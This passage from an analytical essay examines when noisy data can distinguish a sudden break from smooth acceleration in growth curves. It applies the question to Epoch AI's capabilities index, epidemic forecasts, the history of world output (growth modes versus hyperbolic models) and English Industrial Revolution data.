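When several curves remain plausible, an analyst can average their forecasts. *Technological Forecasting* compared 29 growth models on simulated data, found it easier to identify a class of plausible curves than the best one, and so combined forecasts. In the eight-year example above, averaging the logarithms of the forecasts from the quadratic and from the break model with a searched-for date gives a typical error of 0.66 doublings, between the two models' separate errors of 0.59 and 0.78. Averaging helps less at long horizons,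 where one curve may forecast a level thirty times as high as another and the average may match neither possible future.

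## When the data can decide and when they cannot

Before averaging forecasts that differ thirtyfold, an analyst should check whether the data could have ruled one of them out. To do this, the analyst fits the two curves as closely as possible to each other and compares the largest remaining gap with the noise in the measurements. If the gap is much smaller than the noise and there are few measurements, which curve fits better is largely a matter of chance.

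### The gap between a quadratic and a kinked line

Suppose the logarithm of a quantity, or an index such as the ECI, follows the quadratic a + bt + ct² for T years. We can approximate it with two straight lines, one for each half of the record. The quadratic's average slope is b + cT/2 in the first half and b + 3cT/2 in the second, so the lines' slopes differ by D = cT.

Now join the ends of the curve in each half with a straight line. The curve sags below this line, most of all in the middle of the half, where the gap is cT²/16. Lowering both lines by half that amount balances the errors. The curve then lies above the lines at the ends of each half and below them in between, but never by more than cT²/32. Since D = cT,

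largest gap = D × T/32

Both lines moved down by the same amount, so they still meet, forming a kink without a jump. The formula also works in the other direction, so if growth had a kink in the middle of the record, the best quadratic would miss it by at most D × T/32.

In the invented record from the first section, growth rises over 32 years from an eighth of a doubling a year to a quarter. The largest gap between the smooth curve and the one with a break is therefore an eighth of a doubling, or 9 percent, so measurements accurate to 10 percent could not distinguish them.

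For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The slope was about 8 points a year before the kink and 15 after it. If the kink is in the middle of those four years, the largest gap between the kinked line and the closest quadratic curve is 7 × 4/32, or about 0.9 points. Epoch AI said when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gap of 0.9 points is equivalent to a difference of roughly 13 percent in time horizon.

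Single ECI scores are much less certain than that. In a more recent Epoch AI table, the 90 percent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. These intervals are about ten and seven times as wide as the gap.

However, the intervals may exaggerate the problem. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they describe a model's position relative to two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which have no uncertainty by definition. An error in a benchmark's estimated steepness may shift a whole group of neighbouring scores together without scattering them around the trend. The scatter is a better guide, and the AIC that Epoch AI reports for its kinked line implies a typical residual of about 2.8 points, still three times the largest gap.

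### The gap between an S-curve and an exponential

A logistic curve equals its early exponential multiplied by 1 − f, where f is the share of the ceiling reached so far. On a log scale, the curve therefore falls below the exponential by

gap = −ln(1 − f)

This is the gap from an exponential whose growth rate we know exactly. An analyst who fits an exponential to the whole record will choose a slightly lower rate, which hides most of the gap. The last column below gives the largest gap left after that fit when the record starts at 1 percent of the ceiling.

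| Share of ceiling reached | Gap from the early exponential | Largest gap from the best-fitting exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 0.33 |

When growth has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, an exponential fitted to the data so far is within half a percent of every measurement, although growth will soon fall far below it. At the halfway point, the exponential that matched the early data is twice as high as the measured value, but one fitted to all the data so far is still within about 15 percent of every measurement.

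These figures assume that the curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point would contain no information about the ceiling. The paper also includes a simulation of two epidemics whose case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because until then the infection spreads mainly through a small group that differs from everyone else.

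Knowing more about the process does not always make estimates more accurate. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. But the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19, so knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias without making a typical estimate more accurate. The test was also fairly easy, because the prior for the ceiling ran from 0 to 2 and so was centred on the right answer.

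### Why an epidemic's peak is hard to forecast

An epidemic can slow visibly before the data show whether cases will soon start to fall. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added lockdowns to a standard model of infection. In their model, a lockdown always bends the curve of active cases downward on a log plot. If the lockdown is strict enough, the growth rate falls below zero and cases peak. If it is slightly too weak, the growth rate settles at a lower positive value and cases keep growing exponentially until the disease runs out of people to infect. The early part of the bend looks much the same in both cases.

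When fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed, the model matched the past well but gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on simulated data without noise, the possible futures still varied widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Exact measurements of a known curve would, in principle, determine it. But a forecaster must allow for some noise, and near the threshold between control and continued growth, tiny changes in the parameters produce opposite outcomes.

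Analysts have had more success recognizing turning points soon after they happen. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, found that analysts could have detected three turning points 5, 7 and 10 days after they occurred.

### Simulating records and refitting the curves

The gap formulas are quick, but they leave out the number of measurements, their spacing and the search for a break date. A simulation can include all of these. It extends the simulated likelihood ratio to every candidate curve and shows how often the whole procedure gets the right answer:

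1. Fit every candidate to the real record, together with a noise model.
2. Treat one fitted curve as the truth, and generate 1,000 records from it at the same dates as the real measurements, with noise of realistic size and persistence.
3. Process each simulated record exactly like the real one. If the real series contains only record-setters, simulate all the releases and keep only the record-setters.
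4. Fit every candidate to each simulated record, searching for any break date again, and note which one has the best score.
5. Repeat with each of the other fitted curves as the truth, and tabulate the winners.

A rough calculation shows what the table might look like for the ECI. It assumes 17 evenly spaced points over four years and independent errors with a spread of 2.8 points. Any kink falls in the middle of the record, and the analyst knows this in advance. The true curve is a straight line, a kink from 8 to 15 points a year, or the matching quadratic, whose slope rises steadily from 4.5 to 18.5. The analyst chooses by AIC. The figures are rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

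| True curve | Chooses straight line | Chooses kink | Chooses quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Kink | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Quadratic | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The analyst would detect the speedup about 95 percent of the time, but would often get its shape wrong. If the comparison favored the kink, the odds of a kink over a quadratic would rise from even to a little less than 2 to 1.

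The real data are probably less informative than the calculation suggests. Persistent shocks would make every row worse, and so would having to search for the break date. The frontier models in Epoch AI's table are also very unevenly spaced in time. Only six of the 17 came out before the estimated break in April 2024, four of them within about three months of each other.

### How well can a sudden speed-up be detected?

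*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test how quickly the method behind the ECI would detect an acceleration. In the simulations, AI capability rises linearly until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks keeps rising at its old rate. Each simulated AI system is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The analysis estimates capability from the scores alone, then fits a kinked line to the best systems, searching for the date of the kink. It reports an acceleration if the second slope is steep enough relative to the first.

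With moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all systems sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which rose about fourfold when noise increased from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was 27 percent faster when every system sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made surprisingly little difference.

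However, the procedure also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If a given period had a 10 percent chance of containing a real acceleration, and the procedure detected every real one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate. The paper therefore recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

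The fast detection and the false alarms probably have the same cause. Soon after a possible break, the second slope depends on only a few months of data, so it can easily come out twice as steep as the first by chance. On the real data, the procedure found a kink in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the paper's threshold of 2. That threshold has little meaning in itself, because if the pace had exactly doubled, roughly half of all estimates would fall below it.

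The simulations may also assume too little noise. The paper's appendix gives an example in which capability has a random spread of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 points on the ECI scale. That is less than half the scatter around the real frontier trend. The tests did include noisier cases, however.

A more basic limitation is that every simulated acceleration has a single, sharp breakpoint. The tests therefore measure how well the method distinguishes a break from no change, but not from a gradual acceleration. In a summary of the paper, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual and need other methods. Its analysis of the 17 record-setting models has the same limitation, since it compared the kinked line only with a straight one.

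### What makes the curves easier to tell apart

A longer record helps most. If growth follows the same two slopes for twice as long, with the same number of measurements a year, the largest gap and the number of points both double. This improves the analyst's chances as much as collecting eight times as many measurements over the original period. The table extends the rough calculation for the ECI and covers only the choice between the kink and the quadratic.

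| Record | Chance of choosing the wrong shape |
|---|---|
| 17 points over 4 years | 35% |
| Four times as many points | 23% |
| Half the noise | 23% |
| 34 points over 8 years | 15% |

The extra years of data need to be on both sides of the change. If growth was steady for a long time before a supposed break, a quadratic that fits the recent rise will fit the early years badly. A quadratic will also fit badly if growth is steady for a long time afterwards. But older data help only if the same process was at work, and adding decades that contain an earlier break may make both the quadratic and the single-break model fit badly.

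Only measurements close to the change can show how sudden it was. Suppose the ECI's slope rose from 8 to 15 over a year instead of overnight. By the bent-cable formula, the index would differ from a sharp kink by at most 0.9 points, and only during that year. The ECI's frontier has a single point, GPT-4, in the 23 months between March 2022 and February 2024, so a wide interval for the date of the break is to be expected. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

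Noise in the points near the change can also matter a great deal. Epoch AI's older table has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, and its score of 132.3 makes it one of the 17 frontier models. The newer table lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. The May score, which falls just after the estimated break, is therefore 5 points lower in the newer table, a difference more than five times the gap that would separate the two curves.

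Using benchmarks of the right difficulty can reduce noise in an index like the ECI. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50 percent on a very hard mathematics test determines a system's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95 percent leaves an uncertainty of 4 points, because the test can hardly distinguish between systems that get nearly everything right. According to the essay, these figures depend on simplified assumptions, especially near the top of the scale.

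A second series helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If two equally good series have errors with a correlation of 0.5, together they provide only a third more information than one alone. The ECI and METR's time horizons both began growing faster in 2024, but Lewis suggests in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a shared measurement problem might explain both accelerations.

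A second series may also give a different result from the first. Todd discusses an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outside estimates placed Mythos, an Anthropic model, on the existing ECI trend, but on Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agentic tasks, in which an AI system has to carry out many steps on its own. If so, both indices may be accurate but measure different abilities.

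An analyst who knows what caused a change can sometimes date it without searching the data. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, could not forecast the turning point from case counts alone. But the mosquitoes that carry the virus become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. With a date assumed in advance, estimates of the outbreak's final size stabilized as data came in, and they were more accurate when the assumed date was closer to the true one. A cause proposed after seeing the bend is much less useful, because almost any month in the history of AI contains a release that could explain it.

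Adding interpolated values, or more systems tested on the same flawed benchmark, hardly helps to distinguish a break from smooth acceleration. The date of a measurement also matters, because the quadratic and its best-fitting kinked line cross at about 7, 43, 57 and 93 percent of the way through the record. Even a very precise measurement at one of those dates would not favour either curve. A high R² does not distinguish them either, since both will have one.

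### Weighting the forecasts in a tie

When the data cannot distinguish between the curves, an analyst should forecast with all of them and weight each by how plausible it was before the analyst saw the data and how well it fits, after a penalty for its number of parameters. If the curves score equally on the information criterion, the weights are the same as the prior weights.

It is better to divide the prior weight between a break and smooth acceleration first, and then among the curves of each kind, so that neither explanation gains weight by having more versions on the list. Suppose a kink, a quadratic, a double exponential and a hyperbola all fit equally well, much as four curves do on METR's time horizons. With equal weight on each curve, acceleration would start at 75 percent because three of the four curves accelerate.

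Some published forecasts openly use judgment. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate coding by combining three methods in a weighted mixture. It gives the most weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because that method has a clearer endpoint than extrapolating revenue or time horizons.

As a small example, the table gives the forecast rise in the ECI after December 2025 under the kinked line and the matching quadratic, both measured from where the kinked line ends.

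| Time after the record ends | Kink | Quadratic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.5 | 10.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 year | 15 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 years | 30 | 44.9 | 14.9 |

Suppose the kink is narrowly preferred to the quadratic and, as in the simulation table, has a weight of about 65 percent. The average forecast for two years ahead is then a rise of 35 points, which neither curve predicts. Averaging the probabilities of a particular event, using the same weights, is more useful. If each forecast has a standard error of 5 points, the chance of a rise of more than 38 points is about 5 percent under the kink and 92 percent under the quadratic. The weighted chance is 36 percent, but someone who planned only for the kink would assume it was 5 percent.

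The analyst should also say in advance which future measurement would change the weights. A reading one year after the record ends would not be enough, because the slope after the kink is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that slope extends up to 18 points a year, and at that slope the kink model's prediction would be only 3 points below the quadratic's after one year. After two years the gap would be 9 points, about three times the usual scatter.

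The best score in December 2027 is therefore the first reading likely to separate the curves. Starting from 154, the last frontier score in the record, the kink forecasts about 184, or 190 with the steeper slope, and the quadratic forecasts about 199. A score near 184 would be strong evidence against the quadratic, and one near 199 would be strong evidence against a single break, though a second break could also explain the higher score.

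Specifying the series beforehand is just as important. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model scored 166 on the general index, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software version. The 6-point gap between the last two is as large as the difference between the kink and the quadratic after a year, so an analyst who chose the version afterwards could find support for either curve. Epoch AI notes that old scores may shift when it refits the index with new results, so the starting and final scores should come from the same version of the table.

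## World output over ten thousand years

Gross world product (GWP), the estimated total output of the world economy, is among the longest series in which researchers have tried to distinguish a break from smooth acceleration. In Roodman's version, output rose 46,000-fold, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The researchers agree that growth sped up but disagree about how. Some see a few long periods of exponential growth, with farming and then industry each bringing a much faster rate. Others see a single hyperbola, in which the growth rate has risen with the size of the economy throughout, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from that curve.

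### Growth as a few exponential modes

Hanson fitted 54 estimates of world output reaching back to two million BCE, most of them from a series by the economist Brad De Long. The preferred model has three exponentials: h for hunting, f for farming and i for industry. It joins them by applying the two-mode formula from the section on candidate curves twice:

y = ((h^a + f^a)^(b/a) + i^b)^(1/b)

As before, a = 2.4 and b = 0.094.

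| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Growth in output it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of the series | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 580-fold so far |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode brought a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. The timing is much less certain. If each mode lasts until it has multiplied output as much as an earlier one did, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth that happens while a mode is the largest gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, in the abstract of the final version. A stronger claim seems hard to justify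 from so few past transitions.

Although this is the best-known model of growth by breaks, its industrial revolution is very gradual. By the speed formula given earlier, γ = b(g₂ − g₁), the growth rate was a tenth of the way from farming's rate to industry's in about 1806 and will be nine-tenths of the way in about 2234. Growth rises throughout the two centuries with the best data, much as it does on a hyperbola. The two curves differ mainly in their later growth, which levels off at 11 percent a year in the three-mode model.

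Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year mode, which becomes dominant in 1730, has no obvious interpretation and seems only to slow the transition to industry. So the number of modes found in history depends partly on the formula that joins them. Both models have eight parameters, and the three-mode version has 8.5 percent less squared error. If the 54 errors were independent, the three-mode version would lead by 4.8 AIC points. But the errors of the plain sum come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker.

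The best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent, against 1.8 percent for the sum of four exponentials, and it reaches infinity in 2004. If the errors were independent, the sum's BIC would be more than 150 points better. That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because a fit of levels against time counts a lasting shock again at every later date. The sum has eight parameters and can fit such shocks, which the hyperbola, with three, mostly cannot.

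A forecast from 1900 is more informative. Using only earlier data, the sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. The four-exponential result is impressive for a century-long forecast, but it covers only one cut-off date, and Hanson had seen the whole record before choosing four terms. The hyperbola was not tested in the same way.

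### The hyperbola, from doomsday to diffusion

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted their 1960 hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. On their curve, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster and his coauthors did not mean the exact date seriously. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin runs to 2032, but population growth is now so slow that the extra years make no difference. Rocha (2026) adds, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits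 to hold the population down. Instead, people chose to have fewer children.

The hyperbolic equation's failure took a long time to show. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's population figures stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. The hyperbola had a B close to 1, so its growth rate is about one divided by the years left before the curve reaches infinity. That gives about 1.7 percent in 1968, and the curve did not reach 2.1 percent until 1979. Population had therefore probably risen above the curve, and the gap took until the 1990s to close. Anyone comparing growth rates instead of levels could have detected the failure more than a decade earlier.

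Kremer's 1993 study extended the population series to a million years. Kremer usually assumed that income per person stays at a fixed subsistence level, so population can stand in for output. Using data up to 1960, just before global fertility began to fall, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Kremer also tested for an effect of scale by checking whether technology had advanced faster in isolated societies that started with more people. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of one global series. However, based on population size alone, we would have expected the Industrial Revolution to happen in China or India, not Britain.

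Roodman's diffusion model applies the same idea to output. Fitting it to 36 observations since 10,000 BCE gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. The model's median date for output to explode is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years, and the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 1 in 10^69.

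That last figure is the chance if the model is correct. An analyst who thought there was a 10 percent chance that growth no longer depends on scale would put the probability of no explosion at 10 percent or more.

The actual series mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 histories simulated from the fitted model. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test, because the model's parameters were estimated from the same series and the simulated histories vary enormously. Among twenty that Roodman plots, one explodes before 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE.

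The estimates change only moderately with the data:

| Data used | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Older figures lowered in line with their uncertainty | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Older figures raised in the same way | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Using annual figures after 1950 lowers B to 0.43, a bigger change than any in the table. But every estimate is well above zero, so the finding that growth has risen with the level of output does not depend on these choices.

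However, raising or lowering all the old figures together is a weak test. It multiplies or divides output in 10,000 BCE by 2.7 and output in year 1 by 2.1, so total growth between the two dates changes by only 28 percent. If the first figure is too high and the second too low, estimated growth could be wrong by much more.

The fourth row raises a different concern. With data up to 2000, the model predicted that output would become infinite in 31 years. Nineteen years later, the predicted date was still 28 years away because it had shifted 16 years later. If growth had stopped accelerating, we would expect the predicted date to recede like this, almost as fast as time passes.

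### Forecasts from earlier data

Roodman tested the diffusion model more directly by fitting it to the data before each observation and simulating what should come next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits by then included the earlier surge. Observations since 1960 have been low relative to the simulations, especially the four since 1990.

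If the model were right, each of the 14 observations tested would have a 10 percent chance of landing above the 90th percentile, independently of the others. Three such observations in a row would occur somewhere in the series only about 1 percent of the time. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would imply.

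After a break, an accelerating curve predicts values that are first too low and then too high. But a hyperbola with shocks that last a century would also produce long runs of high and low values. The test is therefore strong evidence against a hyperbola with independent shocks, but only moderate evidence for separate growth modes.

Recent growth is also a problem for some of the mode models. As calculated earlier, a noise-free hyperbola with B = 0.55 that explodes in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. For the same year, growth in Hanson's three-mode model should be 5.5 percent, halfway between its farming and industry rates, because the two modes contribute equally in 2020. His sum of four exponentials gives 4.6 percent.

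These two figures need an adjustment before we can compare them with actual growth. De Long's series includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000, to allow for better and more varied goods. Spread evenly, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, which we subtract in the table.

| Model | Growth in 2019, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola reaching infinity in 2047 | 6.5 |
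| Three modes | 4.8 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 3.9 |
| Actual average, 2000 to 2019 | 3.7 |

The sum of four exponentials comes closest, and this is a real forecast because its data ended in 2000. But by 2019 its fastest term accounts for nearly all of output, so the forecast is essentially that late-twentieth-century growth would continue. Any curve with a constant recent growth rate would have done about as well. The comparison does show that "growth modes" covers more than one hypothesis. In the three-mode version, the growth rate keeps rising for two more centuries, so the lack of acceleration since 1960 counts against it as well as against the hyperbola.

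Starting from actual growth of 3.7 percent, the hyperbola would reach infinity in about 2069, not 2047.

### What the oldest figures can bear

The case for continuous acceleration depends on whether growth rose between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the evidence for that period is poor. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six candidate datasets for world population and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies most of the ancient figures in these studies, as admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky".

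Published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent. Roodman warns, however, that they are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

The figure for year 1 matters most. The usual estimates of world population are about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how the average growth rates change if only the year 1 figure is wrong. The last column gives the speed-up that a hyperbola with B = 0.55 would predict, a value close to Roodman's estimate of B for population.

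| Population in year 1 | Growth before year 1 | Growth from year 1 to 1500 | Speed-up | Speed-up on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 0.031% a year | 0.107% a year | 3.5 times | 3.9 times |
| 170 million | 0.037% a year | 0.061% a year | 1.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 255 million | 0.042% a year | 0.034% a year | 0.8 times | 4.4 times |

If the true figure for year 1 was half the usual estimate, the record fits the hyperbola well. If it was one and a half times the usual estimate, growth slowed slightly, and a single farming mode with a constant growth rate describes the record better. Both figures are within Roodman's 75 percent margin of uncertainty for that year, so the ancient data are too uncertain to distinguish the two readings.

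The usual figure does not favour the hyperbola either, because it shows growth rising by much less than the hyperbola predicts. Doubts about the data for this period therefore weaken the case against continuous acceleration as well as the case for it.

The output figures add little independent information because, for most dates before 1500, nobody has estimated income per person directly. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell in proportion with population on a log scale. Under this assumption, income per person falls slightly, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer.

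Different methods can disagree about the direction of change. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that income fell from $467 to $453 over the first millennium, while De Long's method shows it rising from $404 to $494. Income changed so little before 1500 that errors in estimating it matter much less than errors in estimating population.

The shape of the curve before 10,000 BCE depends largely on which population guesses are used. Kremer and Roodman used figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Together with 4 million in 10,000 BCE, these figures imply successive doubling times of 233,000, 158,000 and 58,000 years, which looks like acceleration.

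Hanson substituted two other population estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. These imply a doubling time of 221,000 years between those dates and 247,000 years afterward, which looks like steady exponential growth. The hunting mode's doubling time of 224,000 years is close to what a straight line through these points on a log scale would give.

Neither set of figures is reliable. The figure of 10,000 comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of living people, and many others may have been alive at the time. The figure of half a million seems to contain an arithmetical error. Roodman multiplied the area and population density given in the original paper and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. The preferred version of the diffusion model leaves out this period, partly because ideas may have spread very differently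 before language. A model of growth modes could reasonably do the same, but its data would then include only one transition.

If the estimate of world output in 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten, average growth over the next ten thousand years would change by only 0.023 percentage points a year. Even with an error that large, growth in that period was certainly far below the several percent a year of recent decades. The old data can therefore show that growth sped up enormously, but not whether it was already speeding up before about 1500.

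### Steps, or noise around a curve

Garfinkel's critique starts from this weakness in the data. When Garfinkel regressed population growth on population up to 1700, the estimates of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. A value of zero means exponential growth, so even if we take the figures at face value, the preindustrial record does not clearly show acceleration. It also doesn't rule out a substantial effect of scale, since the top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55.

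Defenders of the hyperbolic model object that a regression on many short intervals detects a slow trend poorly, because growth over short intervals is mostly noise. They prefer to compare average growth over periods that are far apart. That comparison is more sensitive to a gradual rise, but it relies heavily on a few estimates of output, including the doubtful figure for year 1.

Because the data do little to settle the question, Garfinkel relies more on what historians know about how these economies worked. Farming societies could accumulate land, animals and tools in ways that mobile foragers could not. Industrial societies differ from farming ones in their energy sources, transport, education, institutions and organised research. If several of these changed within a few centuries, a transition from one kind of growth to another is at least as plausible as a single process throughout.

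The usual reply is that a long list of causes suggests gradual change. If growth depends on seven factors that each improve at their own time, the total should rise fairly smoothly. A step requires something that makes them change together. A tipping point could do this. For example, growing trade might raise wages, high wages might make labour-saving machines worthwhile, and the machines might then make research profitable. But supporting this account requires evidence that each change led to the next, not just that each occurred. The case for a step is stronger for the shift from hunting to farming. Farmed food can grow unnoticed alongside gathered food until it becomes the larger share, and total growth then rises quickly.

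Defenders of the hyperbola also point out that random noise produces apparent steps even in hyperbolic growth. A century of good luck raises output, and higher output raises growth, so the result looks like a revolution, while a century of bad luck looks like stagnation.

Garfinkel gathered studies that estimate ancient populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, and many show a surge when intensive farming began in a region. Two exponentials fit many of these series well. But the supposed turning point is a different kind of event in each place, and an analyst who can choose its date after seeing the data can fit two exponentials to almost any noisy, accelerating series. Garfinkel put the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for distinguishing a break from smooth acceleration at about one in three.

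Supporters of growth modes attribute the opposite problem, an industrial transition that looks too smooth, to averaging across countries. Industry began in a few countries and spread to others over two centuries, so the world total would rise gradually even if each country changed abruptly. The same averaging turned sharp breaks into a bent cable earlier. This explanation makes the idea of modes more flexible but harder to test with a world total, since growth modes and smooth acceleration now both predict a gradual rise.

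At one extreme of the debate, *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) denies that there was any industrial take-off and argues that world output followed one stable hyperbola, then moved to a slower path. Part of its evidence is a plot of one divided by output, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. This plot is badly suited to finding a take-off because it squeezes all the growth since 1820, about a hundredfold, into a thin strip near zero. The paper's claim also conflicts with the high readings for 1820, 1870 and 1913 in the diffusion model, which allows for noise.

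Theory gives the hyperbola some support. Roodman shows that standard growth models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as technology or population, grows steadily on its own. If output feeds back into every input, growth generally speeds up or collapses. Even under this theory, acceleration need not lead to an explosion. In one simulation where production also depletes natural resources, output accelerates for thousands of years before falling to almost nothing. The theory therefore makes past acceleration less surprising but does not predict how long it will last.

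The hyperbola is also simpler, but by less than the full parameter counts suggest. The diffusion has four parameters and Hanson's models have eight, before counting any for noise, but three of the eight describe the hunting era and its transition. For data since 10,000 BCE, a model with only farming and industry needs five parameters, plus one for the noise. With 36 observations, the BIC penalty for the two extra parameters would be about 7 points.

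Better forecasts could easily offset the two-mode model's penalty for complexity. If the errors are roughly normal, a model scores 2.7 points worse on an observation at the 95th percentile than on one at the median. A two-mode model that moved the three high nineteenth-century observations to the median would gain about 8 points, provided it did no worse on the rest. The penalty is therefore too small to settle the question without fitting both models.

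No one appears to have published that comparison. Roodman found that the diffusion fits decisively better than constant exponential growth, but did not compare it with a sequence of modes. The earlier hyperbola studies generally gave no standard errors, and Hanson minimised squared errors without specifying a model for the errors. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) compares curves, but both are hyperbolas. In that paper, a quadratic hyperbola (B = 0.5) fits output between year 1 and 1973 better than a simple one (B = 1). The better-fitting value is close to the diffusion's 0.55, though both studies depend heavily on Maddison's figures. The paper's data also stop in 1973, before most of the slow growth that hyperbolas fit poorly.

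A fair comparison would give both models the same kind of lasting shocks and the same allowance for errors in the data. The analyst would refit both models at the end of each century and score their hindcasts a century ahead. Supporters of growth modes would also have to specify, without hindsight, how likely a new mode is at any time and how fast output might grow in it.

Some supporters of modes would prefer to score each side only on the probability it gives to output growing more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took. That probability is closer to what people want to know about the coming century. But such growth has occurred at most twice in the record, around the two revolutions, and the first case depends on guessed populations. With only one or two events, the score would depend mostly on the probability each side had assigned to a revolution before looking at the data.

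## The Industrial Revolution and modern productivity

England's economic records are much better than those for the world as a whole. Wage series reach back to the thirteenth century and good population estimates start in 1540, so the data cover long periods before and after the Industrial Revolution. If any historical data can show whether growth took off suddenly or accelerated gradually, these should. For the twentieth century, economists can also measure total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) for many countries.

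### A smaller take-off

On the traditional view, English growth took off around 1800. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the early growth estimates downward. According to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts put growth in output per person at 0.31 percent a year in 1700–60 and only 0.35 percent in 1780–1801. Estimates of the economy's level in the mid-nineteenth century hardly changed, so slower growth up to then implies a higher starting level. The revision therefore moved some of the growth to before the Industrial Revolution.

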